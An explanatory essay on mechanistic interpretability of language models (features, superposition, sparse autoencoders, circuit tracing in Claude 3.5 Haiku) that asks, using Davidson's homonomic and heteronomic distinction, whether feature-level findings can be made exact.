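# Can findings about a neural network's internal features be made precise in terms of those features?

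## What features are and what the question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a trained neural network by the computation inside it. A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable parameters, called weights. Training adjusts the weights gradually over many examples, so the network's builders choose how it learns but not the method it ends up using. Researchers usually describe that method in terms of *features*, which are patterns of internal activity that respond to something recognisable, such as a place name or a false statement. They state findings as rules about these features, for example that the network gives a certain answer when certain features are active together.

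The rules have exceptions. A more careful rule that mentions further features might have none. Or perhaps every rule stated in terms of features has exceptions, and a precise rule would have to describe the network in other terms, such as weights or beliefs and goals. The answer depends largely on what a feature is and how researchers find one.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or parts of words) and computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in layers, each of which computes a list of numbers, the *activation*, for each token. A list of d numbers represents a point in d-dimensional space, or an arrow from the origin to that point. In large models, d is in the thousands. Each layer adds to the activation in two steps. First,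 attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones. Then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's activation separately.

Some neurons in image networks respond to curves and to little else, but a single neuron, which is one number in the list, can also respond to several unrelated things. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) gives the example of a neuron that responds both to pictures of cats and to pictures of cars. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*, and they are common in language models. A rule that begins "when this neuron is active" is not much use for the neuron in this example, because its activity doesn't show whether the network is dealing with a cat or a car.

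The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons. A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but if the angles can be slightly less than 90 degrees, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with d. A network could therefore give each of a great many features its own direction. These features would interfere with one another, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others. The interference stays low if each feature is rarely active, since two features are then seldom active at once.

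*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) shows this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were common, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

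Whether superposition occurs in large language models is less settled. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class it as a hypothesis and point out that polysemantic neurons don't prove it. Bereska and Gavves describe two other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. The features might be at right angles to one another but not line up with the neurons, or noise during training might spread one feature across several neurons.

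### Taking an activation apart

If features are directions, somebody has to find the directions. The usual tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a small second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

activation = (strength of feature 1 × direction of feature 1) + (strength of feature 2 × direction of feature 2) + … + reconstruction error

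One half of the autoencoder, the encoder, computes the strengths from the activation. The other half, the decoder, holds the directions and adds them up in those proportions. The full list of directions is the *feature dictionary*, and it is longer than the activation itself, often several times longer. Training minimises

(length of the error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths),

where λ is a number that the researcher picks and no strength may fall below zero. The left-hand term keeps the error small. The right-hand term pushes most strengths to zero, so that only a few features are active for any one token. Researchers usually fix the length of every direction at 1. Otherwise the autoencoder could satisfy the penalty with tiny strengths and very long directions, with no gain in sparsity.

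Suppose a dictionary holds the directions (1,0), (0,1) and (0.6,0.8), and the activation is (2.1,0.1). One description of this activation is 2 × (1,0), which leaves a reconstruction error of (0.1,0.1). Another is 2.1 × (1,0) plus 0.1 × (0,1), which is exact but uses two features. If the loss is the squared error plus λ times the sum of the coefficients, it is 0.02 + 2λ for the first description and 2.2λ for the second. The one-feature description therefore has the lower loss of the two when λ exceeds 0.1. Whether the small remainder counts as a weakly active feature or as error depends in part on the researcher's choice of λ.

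The example also shows interference. Projecting the activation onto the third feature's direction, (0.6, 0.8), gives 2.1 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 1.34, a strong reading for a feature that neither description uses. The encoder has to filter out such false readings.

In real models the error is large. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that researchers replaced activations in GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million features. The altered model predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Other researchers could predict much of the error from the activation, so the dictionary is missing something with structure.

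A *transcoder* is closely related to a sparse autoencoder. It takes the input to an MLP block and predicts the block's output using a few active features. Its features therefore describe a step in the computation, while a sparse autoencoder's features describe the activations at one point in the network. Sharkey and colleagues caution that the features from both tools are patterns in the activations on either side of a mechanism, and that the mechanism itself is in the weights.

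### Reading, naming and testing

A *probe* works in the opposite direction, from a property to a pattern. The researcher collects sentences that do and don't have some property, such as being true, and trains a simple classifier to tell the two groups apart by their activations. Success shows that the activations carry the information, but not that the network uses it. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite an example from BERT, an older language model. A probe could read a word's part of speech from BERT's activations with more than 97% accuracy, yet when other researchers removed the information that such probes use, BERT's predictions hardly changed.

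The features in a dictionary come without names. To give one a *label*, a person or another language model reads the passages on which the feature is strongest and writes down what they seem to share, such as "France" or "legal disclaimers". Labels can fit badly, as the title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) suggests.

To find out what a feature does, researchers run the network on a text, stop at the layer in question, change the activation and let the remaining layers finish. To switch a feature off, they subtract its contribution. In the example above, (2.1,0.1) minus 2 × (1,0) leaves (0.1,0.1), which is the error. To switch a feature on, they add some multiple of its direction. In such a test, Barez and colleagues ask whether the behaviour disappears when the feature is off, whether the feature alone can produce it, and whether the effect matches the label. Joshi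 and colleagues stress that an intervention like this shows an effect on the prompts the researchers tried, and doesn't show that this feature is *the* mechanism.

A *circuit* is a set of features or components, together with the causal links between them, that produces a behaviour. Researchers find circuits by tracing which parts of a network influence which others. One well-studied circuit continues repeated sequences. If a text contains "A B C" and later "A B", attention heads (the separate units that make up attention) attend to what followed the earlier B, and the model predicts C.

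### One finding in four vocabularies

Suppose that whenever a model's "France" and "capital" features are both active, "Paris" is by far the most probable next token. This invented finding is stated in terms of probability because chatbots often draw the next token at random from the probabilities that the model computes.

There are at least four ways to report what happens when the rule holds.

Described in terms of *weights and activations*, a network multiplies certain lists of numbers and produces a high number for "Paris". This description leaves nothing out, and it has no exceptions, because the weights and the text determine the probabilities by arithmetic. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, since researchers can measure and change a network's smallest variables exactly. But the description runs to billions of numbers, so nobody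 can read it. The geometry of the activations, meaning the angles and shapes they form, also belongs to this vocabulary.

In terms of *features*, dictionary entries 4,112 and 907 are active, with strengths of 3.0 and 1.8.

In terms of *labels*, the network has detected France and capital cities. This adds an interpretation, though it sounds like the same report. If entry 4,112 also responds to Quebec, a rule that is true of the entry can be false of France.

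In *psychological or behavioural* terms, the model believes that Paris is the capital of France and is trying to answer the question, which is a stronger claim still. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, note that a system might represent the proposition that the house is on fire and either believe it or intend to bring it about. A feature that represented only the proposition would not distinguish between the two. These researchers also say it is highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs and intentions. Words for behaviour, such as "refuses" or "complies", belong to the same level but assume less about the model's mind.

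### Where the rule fails

The invented rule could break down in quite different ways, and they don't all call for the same vocabulary.

| What goes wrong | Invented case | Terms that would describe it |
|---|---|---|
| Another feature changes the answer | The text asks where the French government sat in 1942, and the model says "Vichy" | Features: add "unless the wartime feature is active" |
| A feature is too weak | The text mentions France in passing and Belgium at length, and the model says "Brussels" | Features, with their strengths |
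| The label misleads | The "capital" feature also responds to money, and the text is about French banks | Labels: rename the feature, or look for finer ones |
| The dictionary has a gap | Two texts give identical feature strengths but different answers | Activations: the difference lies in the reconstruction error |
| Information does not arrive | Both features are active on early tokens, but attention doesn't carry them to the point where the answer comes | Weights and activations, or a circuit that includes attention |
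| The model plays along | The user wants wrong answers for a party game, and the model says "Lyon" | Psychological terms: it is pretending. Possibly features |

A longer rule in the same vocabulary handles the cases in the first two rows, but not the gap in the dictionary. If every feature has the same strength in two texts, no rule built from those features can separate them, however long it is. A bigger dictionary might separate them, though it could have gaps of its own.

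The party game is harder to classify. Suppose the network has a feature that is active whenever it gives a wrong answer on purpose. Then adding one condition repairs the rule. But suppose each way of asking for a wrong answer produces a different internal pattern, and the patterns share nothing except that an observer would call each of them pretending. We could then describe the exception with one psychological word, but describing it in terms of features would take an endless list. We can't tell which case holds for a given model without studying it.

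Writing about psychology in 1970, the philosopher Donald Davidson called a rough rule *homonomic* if adding conditions in its own vocabulary could make it precise, and *heteronomic* if only a different vocabulary could. The question is whether findings about features are homonomic or heteronomic.

### Which sense of "feature"

The answer can depend on what "feature" means, and researchers use the word for several things. Joshi and colleagues count four in the interpretability literature: a single neuron, a direction in activation space, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit. Sharkey and colleagues prefer "latent" for the dictionary entry, to distinguish it from whatever the network itself uses. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses "feature" for something outside the network, namely a human-interpretable property of the input that the model represents.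 Williams and colleagues trace the confusion to a distinction philosophers draw between the *vehicle* of a representation (the internal pattern) and its *content* (what the pattern stands for, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge).

How the Paris rule can be made precise depends on what counts as a feature. If features are neurons, every exception can be described in terms of them, because all the neurons together make up the activations, though the description may be as long as the activations themselves. If features are dictionary entries, they leave out whatever is in the reconstruction error. Counting any direction as a feature would include the error, which is itself a direction with a length, but features would then no longer differ from raw activations. If features are circuit nodes, they can include attention heads, so the case where information fails to arrive can be handled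 by adding a condition to the rule. If features are properties of the text, the rule is no longer about the inside of the network.

The question is trivial if any function of the input counts as a feature. Whenever a rule had exceptions, one could define a feature that is active on exactly the texts where the rule fails, and add "unless that feature is active". The repaired rule would be exact but would explain nothing. Elhage and colleagues considered this definition and found that it didn't fit what they were after. They worked instead with properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and conceded that this is slightly circular. Bereska and Gavves take features to be the units that cannot be split into simpler independent factors, which assumes that the splitting eventually stops. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives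 a reason to doubt this, at least for the dictionaries of features that sparse autoencoders find, which are not a unique decomposition of the network's activity.

In a sense close to that of Barez and colleagues, a feature is a pattern in the network's internal activity, usually a direction, that responds to some property of the input and affects the output. This definition keeps the question meaningful without settling the answer. Requiring an effect rules out the made-to-order feature of the last paragraph, unless the network contains a pattern that does what that feature was defined to do. It also rules out a pattern that is present when a text discusses France but has no effect on the output. A rule based on such a pattern might happen to hold on the texts someone had checked, but there would be little reason to expect it to hold on the next one.

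## Davidson's two kinds of generalisation

The terms *homonomic* and *heteronomic* come from *Mental Events* (1970), where Davidson tries to reconcile three claims that he accepts but that seem to conflict. First, mental events cause physical ones, as when somebody's decisions led to the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck*. Second, wherever one event causes another, a strict law covers the pair, meaning a law without exceptions or "other things being equal" clauses. Third, no strict laws exist by which anyone could predict or explain mental events. The first two claims imply that a strict law covers any decision that helped to sink the ship, but the third seems to rule out such a law.

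Davidson's solution is that causation doesn't depend on how people describe events, but laws do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anomalous Monism* gives the example of a bomb that destroys a bridge. If the explosion was the day's most newsworthy event, then the day's most newsworthy event caused the collapse, but that description doesn't explain why the bridge collapsed. Davidson thought that a decision is also a physical event, and that it falls under a strict law only under a physical description.

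A network's computation is likewise one process that can be described in terms of weights, features, labels or beliefs. It therefore makes sense to ask which of these descriptions allow exact rules.

### Two kinds of rough rule

Davidson's terms "homonomic" and "heteronomic" both apply to rules of thumb, which have exceptions but succeed often enough to be worth trusting. The successes of a homonomic rule give us reason to think that more conditions in the same general vocabulary would improve it, while those of a heteronomic rule point to a precise law in some other vocabulary. Having exceptions doesn't make a rule heteronomic. Steven Yalowitz complains in *Physical Causal Closure, Nomic Generalizations, and the Cause-Law Principle* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2025) that most commentators have missed this.

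The rule that a dropped object falls 4.9 metres in its first second fails for feathers and is slightly off at high altitudes. But a physicist can repair it by mentioning the object's shape and weight, the density of the air and the distance from the centre of the Earth, which are all physical quantities. Davidson thought physicists could go on sharpening such rules indefinitely. If the final physics turns out to be probabilistic, its predictions will never be certain, but no further condition would improve them.

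*Realization, Completers, and Ceteris Paribus Laws in Psychology* (2007) gives a psychological rule to compare with this one. A person who wants something, and believes that a certain act is the most efficient way to get it, will try to perform the act. She won't if she believes the act has consequences she hates more than she likes the goal, thinks she can't do it, gets distracted, or has a severe brain haemorrhage. A psychologist could write most of these exceptions into the rule in psychological terms, but not the haemorrhage, because it isn't a belief, a desire or any other psychological state.

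Davidson's phrase "the same general vocabulary" is loose. He lets physicists draw on further physical concepts, so a rule can be homonomic even if nobody yet has the words to make it precise. But he concedes that he has no criterion for what counts as physical vocabulary, so anyone who applies his terms elsewhere has to decide which added concepts belong to the same vocabulary.

### Why Davidson thought psychology could not be exact

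In Davidson's view, a rule can become exact only if its concepts come from a comprehensive closed theory. The concepts of psychology don't, because too many things that affect the mind are not themselves mental. Rain makes people believe that it is raining, and a blow to the head can stop anyone from doing what they intended. A law of the form

M₁ and M₂ → M₃,

where each M is a mental state or event, will therefore have exceptions. To become exact, it would at least have to take on a physical condition:

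P₁ and M₁ and M₂ → M₃.

Davidson meant a further argument, about what it takes to attribute a belief, to rule out laws of this mixed form as well. Suppose someone tries to define the belief that there is life on Mars without using any mental terms. They might first say that a man has the belief if he makes the sound "Yes" after hearing the sounds "Is there life on Mars?" But this shows what he believes only if he understands English, made the sound on purpose and was answering the question. Each repair to the definition adds another mental condition. Davidson took these repeated failures as a hint that no list of purely physical conditions would ever be enough.

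To explain the pattern, he compared attributing beliefs with measuring length. Nothing can have a length unless "longer than" is transitive:

L(x, y) and L(y, z) → L(x, z).

Suppose measurements seemed to show that a is longer than b, b is longer than c, and c is longer than a. No three numbers could represent these lengths, since they would have to satisfy a > b > c > a. A physicist might blame the measuring method or decide that the objects weren't rigid. But a physicist who gave up transitivity would no longer be measuring length, because transitivity is *constitutive* of length, meaning that it is part of what makes something a length.

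Davidson held that rationality is constitutive of belief and desire in the same way. An interpreter can't assign beliefs to a person one at a time, because the content of each belief depends on how it fits with everything else the person believes, wants and intends. So the interpreter looks for a reading on which the person is mostly consistent and mostly right, and must be ready to revise it as evidence comes in. Suppose a woman says "Lovely weather" as she looks out at a storm. If she then takes an umbrella, we conclude that she was being ironic. A strict law that tied a certain brain state to the belief that the weather is lovely would settle what she believed, whatever she did next. Physicists don't have to interpret the objects they describe as reasonable. Because mental and physical descriptions are held to different standards, Davidson concluded that no strict laws can connect them.

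Davidson said that none of this amounted to a proof, and the argument has a gap. Different standards might still happen to give matching results, so the argument needs a reason why the match couldn't be strict. The interdependence of beliefs isn't enough, because, as Davidson later acknowledged, every system of measurement has that kind of interdependence, including those of physics.

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim tried to fill the gap in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism* sets out his argument. Kim held that, necessarily, anyone who believes p, and believes that p entails q, also believes q, because we couldn't make sense of a believer who broke this rule. If strict laws paired each of these beliefs with a brain state, replacing the beliefs with their brain states would turn the rule into a physical law. But physical laws could have been otherwise, so a necessary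 rule would follow from a law that might have been false. Kim concluded that there can be no such pairing.

But Davidson didn't think principles of rationality held without exception, and people do sometimes fail to draw obvious conclusions. So the contradiction may come from Kim's rule of reasoning, in which case strict pairings between beliefs and brain states remain possible.

William Child suggested instead that psychological rules depend on so many details of the situation that nobody could turn them into strict laws. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a complete list of the conditions under which a struck match lights would also be enormously long, and could still be a strict physical law. Similarly, a rule about a network's features that needs two hundred extra conditions is inconvenient, but it is homonomic if all of them can be stated in terms of features.

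### Laws in a mixed vocabulary

Yalowitz also objects to the distinction itself. Davidson treats every generalisation as either homonomic, leading to a strict law in the original vocabulary, or heteronomic, leading to a strict law in a different one. A strict law that combined the two vocabularies, such as P₁ and M₁ and M₂ → M₃, would fit neither category. But Davidson set out to investigate whether there could be such laws, so he shouldn't exclude them by definition.

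The definition would also make Davidson's argument suspiciously short. Nobody disputes that physical events can interfere with mental ones, so psychological rules can't be made exact in psychological terms alone. If the only other way to make them exact is to drop psychological terms entirely, then no strict law mentions a mental state. Davidson could reach his most controversial conclusion just from the fact that a blow to the head can interrupt a thought, and his discussion of rationality would be unnecessary. Yalowitz therefore sets the two terms aside and asks only whether a law is strict or hedged.

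This is a good reason to stop treating the distinction as exhaustive, but not to give it up. We can still ask whether making a rule precise requires terms from outside its vocabulary, as long as we also ask whether the original terms remain in the precise version. An exact rule about features might still refer to features, along with a few facts about weights.

### Whether rough rules are good enough

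Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, argued that sciences other than basic physics are better off with laws that have exceptions. His example is Gresham's law in economics, that bad money drives out good. When coins of equal face value contain different metals, people spend the coins made of the less valuable metal and keep the others. Money can take the form of strings of shell beads, dollar bills or a signature on a cheque, so a physical description that covered every payment would be a vast list of unrelated items joined by "or". Even supposing Gresham's law is true, Fodor thought it very unlikely that such a list would correspond to anything physicists have laws about.

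He also explained how a law can have exceptions when the underlying physical laws have none. Let S₁ → S₂ be a law of economics. Physically, S₁ can take the forms P₁, P₂, …, Pₙ, and for each of these some physical law leads to a physical form of S₂. Suppose S₁ can also take the form P′, but no physical law leads from P′ to any form of S₂. Whenever S₁ takes the form P′, the economic law fails without any physical law failing.

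Economists could remove the exceptions by writing a separate law for each physical kind of money, but then they would not have the general law about money that they wanted. Fodor preferred to keep the general law, accept its exceptions and leave it to a more basic science to explain them. On this view, a heteronomic rule can be good science as it stands.

The usual objection to hedged laws is that they may have no definite content. "Other things being equal, A leads to B" could mean only that A leads to B except when it doesn't. Earman and Roberts, in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, argue that nobody has found an acceptable way to keep hedged laws from being trivial. They also deny that the laws of fundamental physics need hedges, so defenders of psychology or economics can't reply that every science has the same problem.

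Fodor's account offers a partial defence, because each exception must have an explanation at a lower level. An economist who excuses a failure of Gresham's law must suppose that something specific went differently on that occasion. For a neural network, this requirement is far too easy to meet, because the weights and the text explain every output, and so explain every exception to any rule, even a worthless one. A hedged rule about features needs a harder test. Researchers could state how often they expect the rule to hold, and on what sort of text, and then try it on texts they didn't use to find it.

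### One state, many mechanisms

Fodor's argument relies on *multiple realisation*, in which different lower-level states or processes produce the same higher-level one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives the example of pain, which might be a brain state in mammals, an electronic state in a suitably programmed computer and a state of green slime in an extraterrestrial. If so, no single physical term can replace "pain" in a law. Fodor added that machines with a living creature's psychology could probably be built from almost anything, and would have no neurons.

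Seven years after his argument about rationality, Kim (1992) used multiple realisation to argue against the people who relied on it. His example in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* is jade, a name for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. If every sample tested were jadeite, the results would give no reason to expect the same of nephrite, and a "law of jade" based on them would be a mistake. Kim thought pain would be in the same position if its physical forms had as little in common. Findings about human pain would be no guide to pain in extraterrestrials, and psychology would have to split into separate sciences for separate kinds of creature. McClamrock, in *Emergence Unscathed*, quotes and rejects Kim's verdict that multiply realised psychological kinds would be "disqualified as proper scientific kinds".

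Fodor's paper already contains part of an answer. Any two things, however different physically, have countless properties in common, and a science may study some of those. People accept both shell beads and banknotes because they expect others to accept them in turn, and this shared property is what matters for economics. But this doesn't explain why physically different things should continue to behave alike in cases nobody has checked.

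Sometimes there is a reason why different mechanisms produce the same result. Two companies might build calculators with quite different circuits, test them against the rules of arithmetic and fix any errors. Tests of one calculator would then be some evidence about the other, because the same standard had shaped both. Nothing comparable makes jadeite and nephrite behave alike. Kim's challenge therefore has much more force when nothing makes the different mechanisms produce the same result. In a neural network, training could have this effect. If several mechanisms in one network all produce polite refusals, that may be because training rewarded polite refusals, and a rule about refusing could cover all of them. The mechanisms might still produce different results on texts very unlike the training data.

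### Sorting the exceptions to a feature rule

Writers on interpretability do not seem to have used Davidson's two terms for findings about features, so applying them is a new step and not a summary of anyone's position. The natural way to do it is to take a feature rule that has exceptions and ask what predicts them. There are three possibilities:

1. other features predict them;
2. only the reconstruction error, the geometry of the activations or the weights predict them;
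3. facts about the whole system and its situation predict them, such as what the user has asked for.

Consider again the invented rule that a model answers "Paris" when its "France" and "capital" features are both active. Suppose researchers collect 1,000 texts in which both are active, and find that the model prefers another answer in 80 of them. They could search half of the texts for conditions that predict these exceptions, then check those conditions in the other half. If three more features pick out 38 of the 40 exceptions in the second half, and wrongly pick out hardly any of the cases where the rule holds, then the rule looks homonomic. Switching those features off should also make the model answer "Paris" again. If it doesn't, the features may only accompany whatever causes the exceptions.

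The conditions have to be few compared with the exceptions they cover, because researchers with thousands of features to choose from could find a combination that fits 40 exceptions by chance. They also have to decide which features belong to the same vocabulary. Since Davidson allowed physicists new physical concepts, it seems fair to allow features from a larger dictionary that the same method produced, but not features that researchers construct to fit the exceptions.

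Now suppose that further features account for only 15 of the 40 exceptions, and the reconstruction error accounts for most of the others. The feature vocabulary would then be open, as Davidson said psychology is, because something outside it would be affecting the answer, as a haemorrhage affects what a person does. But Yalowitz's objection applies here too, since researchers might not have to abandon features. A rule could mention both the features and the error, and circuit diagrams with "error nodes" already combine the two. Such a rule could be exact, though part of it would be a list of numbers that nobody could interpret. If the features contributed nothing once the error, geometry and weights were in the rule, the original finding would be heteronomic in Davidson's full sense.

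The user's situation can affect the model's next-token probabilities only through the text, so a psychological description of the model adds no information about the output beyond what the text and the weights already contain. But it may provide a short way to say what the exceptions have in common.

Requests for wrong answers in the party game, in comedy sketches and in quizzes designed to catch out a careless teacher might each produce a different pattern. Researchers could list the three patterns and repair the rule for all the texts they had seen. The list would fail if someone then asked for wrong answers to use in a story about a bad tour guide and this request produced a fourth pattern. The exception "unless the user wants a wrong answer" would still cover the new case. This is multiple realisation inside a single network, and it raises Kim's question of why we should expect the fourth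 pattern to have the same effect as the other three. If the psychological rule keeps succeeding on new kinds of request, that is evidence that something gives the patterns the same effect. The philosophers Daniel Dennett and David Chalmers have each defended describing machines in psychological terms.

For some rules, including facts about the situation adds information as well as making the rule shorter. For example, a rule might say that a statement is true whenever a certain "truth" feature is active. If France moved its capital to Lyon, the feature might still be active for "Paris is the capital of France", and the rule would have a new exception even though the network hadn't changed. No description of the network's internals could reveal that exception, because whether the rule holds depends partly on facts about France.

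### Two differences from Davidson's case

Davidson had to argue that exact laws lie behind the rough ones, and Yalowitz finds his arguments unconvincing because hedged laws might be enough for causation. Davidson also assumed that physical events have physical explanations, which his critics say is too close to what he wanted to prove. Researchers studying a neural network don't need to argue for or assume either claim, because they already have the exact law in full, which is the network's own computation, and nothing outside it interferes apart from hardware faults.

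A feature rule is heteronomic only if an exact version requires another vocabulary. An exact description of the network in terms of weights doesn't show that it does, because there may also be an exact description in terms of features. But the description in terms of weights does let researchers investigate much of Davidson's question by experiment. Davidson could only give reasons to expect that psychological rules couldn't be made exact in psychological terms, whereas researchers can try to refine a feature rule in terms of features, compare its predictions with what the network computes and find the cases where the two differ.

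The other difference is that training a sparse autoencoder does not favour features that would make the network consistent, truthful or sensible. Davidson's argument from rationality therefore gives no reason to think that rules about numbered dictionary entries must stay rough. If they do stay rough, the reason will be something like the openness of the vocabulary.

Some feature labels depend on assuming that the network is rational. To label a feature "France", a person only has to judge what a set of passages share. Labelling a feature "intends to mislead the user" requires the assumption of rationality, because it attributes a propositional attitude, a state such as a belief or desire that is directed at a proposition. Suppose researchers give a feature that label because it is active when the model makes false statements, and then notice that the model corrects most of those statements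 a sentence later. They might decide that the model was making mistakes, or setting up examples in order to refute them, and change the label. The new label would make better sense of what the model did next, but the feature's direction in activation space and its effects on the output would be the same as before.

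## The view that feature findings can be refined with more features

One view is that further features will account for the exceptions to a rule about features, so that findings about features are homonomic. Much interpretability research proceeds as if this were true. When a rule fails, researchers look for another feature that explains the failure, and if they can't find one, they may suspect their dictionary is too small. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) describe reconstruction errors as components that their autoencoders have "not yet" captured, and say they designed their methods with rapid progress in mind.

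### The strong feature hypothesis

This way of working makes most sense if the *strong feature hypothesis* is true. It combines three claims:

- networks store some properties as directions in activation space;
- a network's whole computation consists of operations on such directions;
- each direction stands for something that people can understand.

If all three are true, a complete enough dictionary supplies every condition a rule needs. Researchers rarely state the hypothesis this plainly. Its name comes from a critic, who doubts that everything a network can do has its own feature.

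There is good evidence that networks store some properties as directions. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) discusses a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that other researchers found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. The feature was active when the model received a picture of the bridge or text that named or described it, in several languages. When the researchers greatly increased the feature's strength, the model answered a question about the most calorific food at McDonald's with "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". But even thousands of such examples wouldn't show that everything the network does is an operation on directions.

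Superposition is the reason for believing the more ambitious claim. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes the idea that an ordinary network approximates a much larger one whose computations are not tangled together. If every feature had its own neuron in the larger network, a rule that named enough of these neurons would be exact there. In the real network, the features would interfere with one another, causing some exceptions to the rule. These exceptions could also be described in terms of features, for example by adding "unless feature B is strong enough to look like feature A".

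Beckmann and Queloz expect that some features won't match any human concept. Rules that refer to features by their dictionary numbers could still be exact, even if nobody understood some of those features. The features in a rule need meanings that people can put into words only if the rule refers to them by labels, such as "France".

### How circuit tracing works

To refine a rule, researchers need to know which features affect which others. Anthropic researchers published a method for finding this out in March 2025. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) explains the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues hypothesise that features are the basic units of computation in a model, as cells are the building blocks of organisms, though they admit that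 their idea of a feature is still fuzzy.

The method has five steps.

An ordinary transcoder predicts the output of one MLP block. Ameisen and colleagues train a *cross-layer transcoder*, in which each feature takes the activation at one layer as input and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. This makes the circuits simpler. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with roughly a hundred active for any one token.

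The researchers build a replacement model by swapping the original model's MLP blocks for the transcoder. Because the transcoder's predictions are imperfect, they choose a single prompt and add back whatever the transcoder missed at each point. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each token draws on each earlier token, at the values they had when the original model processed the prompt. For that prompt, the replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original.

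**Trace the connections.** With attention frozen, the input to each feature is a sum. If *a*ₛ is the strength of feature *s*, and *w*ₛₜ is the weight of its connection to feature *t*, then

input to *t* = *a*₁*w*₁ₜ + *a*₂*w*₂ₜ + … + contributions from the prompt's tokens and from the errors.

Feature *t* becomes active if this total passes a threshold. To use invented numbers, suppose a "say Austin" feature has a threshold of 2 and receives 1.5 from "Texas", 1.2 from "say a capital" and −0.1 from the errors. The total is 2.6, so the feature is active, but the total would fall below 2 if either "Texas" or "say a capital" were missing. The researchers draw the contributions as arrows in a diagram called an *attribution graph*.

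The researchers prune the graph because even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Removing the least important ones typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth, while the graph still accounts for about 80% of the behaviour it explained before. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so the researchers group features with related meanings by hand.

The replacement model might reach the same output as the original model through different steps, so the researchers test the graph on the original model. They strengthen or suppress groups of features and compare the effects with those the graph predicts. They choose the groups and labels before they see the results. The way they hold earlier layers fixed guarantees some of the agreement, so they give most weight to changes in the model's output.

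The sum in the tracing step has the form a homonomic rule would need. Each further feature adds a term, and a feature with a negative weight works like an "unless" clause. But the connection weights depend on the attention patterns, so the sum is exact only for the prompt under study, and part of it consists of errors that nobody can interpret. A general rule needs weights that stay the same from one prompt to the next. Ameisen and colleagues estimated such *global weights* and used them to explain how a model adds small numbers, but found that interference often makes them harder to interpret than a graph for a single prompt.

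Researchers outside Anthropic have adopted the method. In a joint account on the interpretability website Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report replications and extensions by people from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and the non-profit EleutherAI.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model continued with "Austin". It might have reached this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it might have memorised a similar sentence.

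The attribution graph contains the two steps. "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which favour naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together then activate "say Austin" features. The researchers concluded that the model also uses a shortcut.

The researchers' tests on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital" instead, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. They then replaced the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

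This result supports a rule based on which *state* features are active, which is more general than "if 'Dallas' and 'capital' are active, the model outputs 'Austin'". The narrower rule would fail if a text mentioned Dallas in passing and then asked for the capital of the state containing Oakland. The state-based rule could give the right prediction for both cities, and the swap shows that state features influence the answer.

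The general rule also has limits. When the researchers replaced "Texas" with places that aren't US states, they sometimes had to make the new features stronger before the answer changed. They suggest that such features fit less naturally into the circuit. An exact rule would have to include how strong each kind of feature must be, and might need a separate condition for the shortcut. Both could be stated in terms of features, but nobody has written the full rule or tested it on a large set of prompts.

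### When a model invents an answer

The second example from Claude 3.5 Haiku starts with the familiar rough rule that language models tend to invent answers to questions about obscure facts. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model to continue the sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", using a name it had no information about, and it wrote "Pickleball". But when they asked the model the question in its role as a chat assistant, it said that it couldn't find a record of such a person. So a question's obscurity is not enough to make the model invent an answer.

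The attribution graphs suggest why. A group of "can't answer" features becomes active by default whenever the text is a conversation between a person and the assistant. "Unknown name" features strengthen them. If the question is about somebody familiar, "known entity" and "known answer" features suppress both groups, and the model goes ahead with an answer. Four questions show how this works:

| Question | Do the "known" features suppress "can't answer"? | Response |
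|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan's sport | Yes | "Basketball" |
| Michael Batkin's sport | No | Declines |
| A paper by Josh Batson, one of the researchers | No | Declines |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher | Yes, though they are weaker than for Jordan | Names a paper that Karpathy didn't write |

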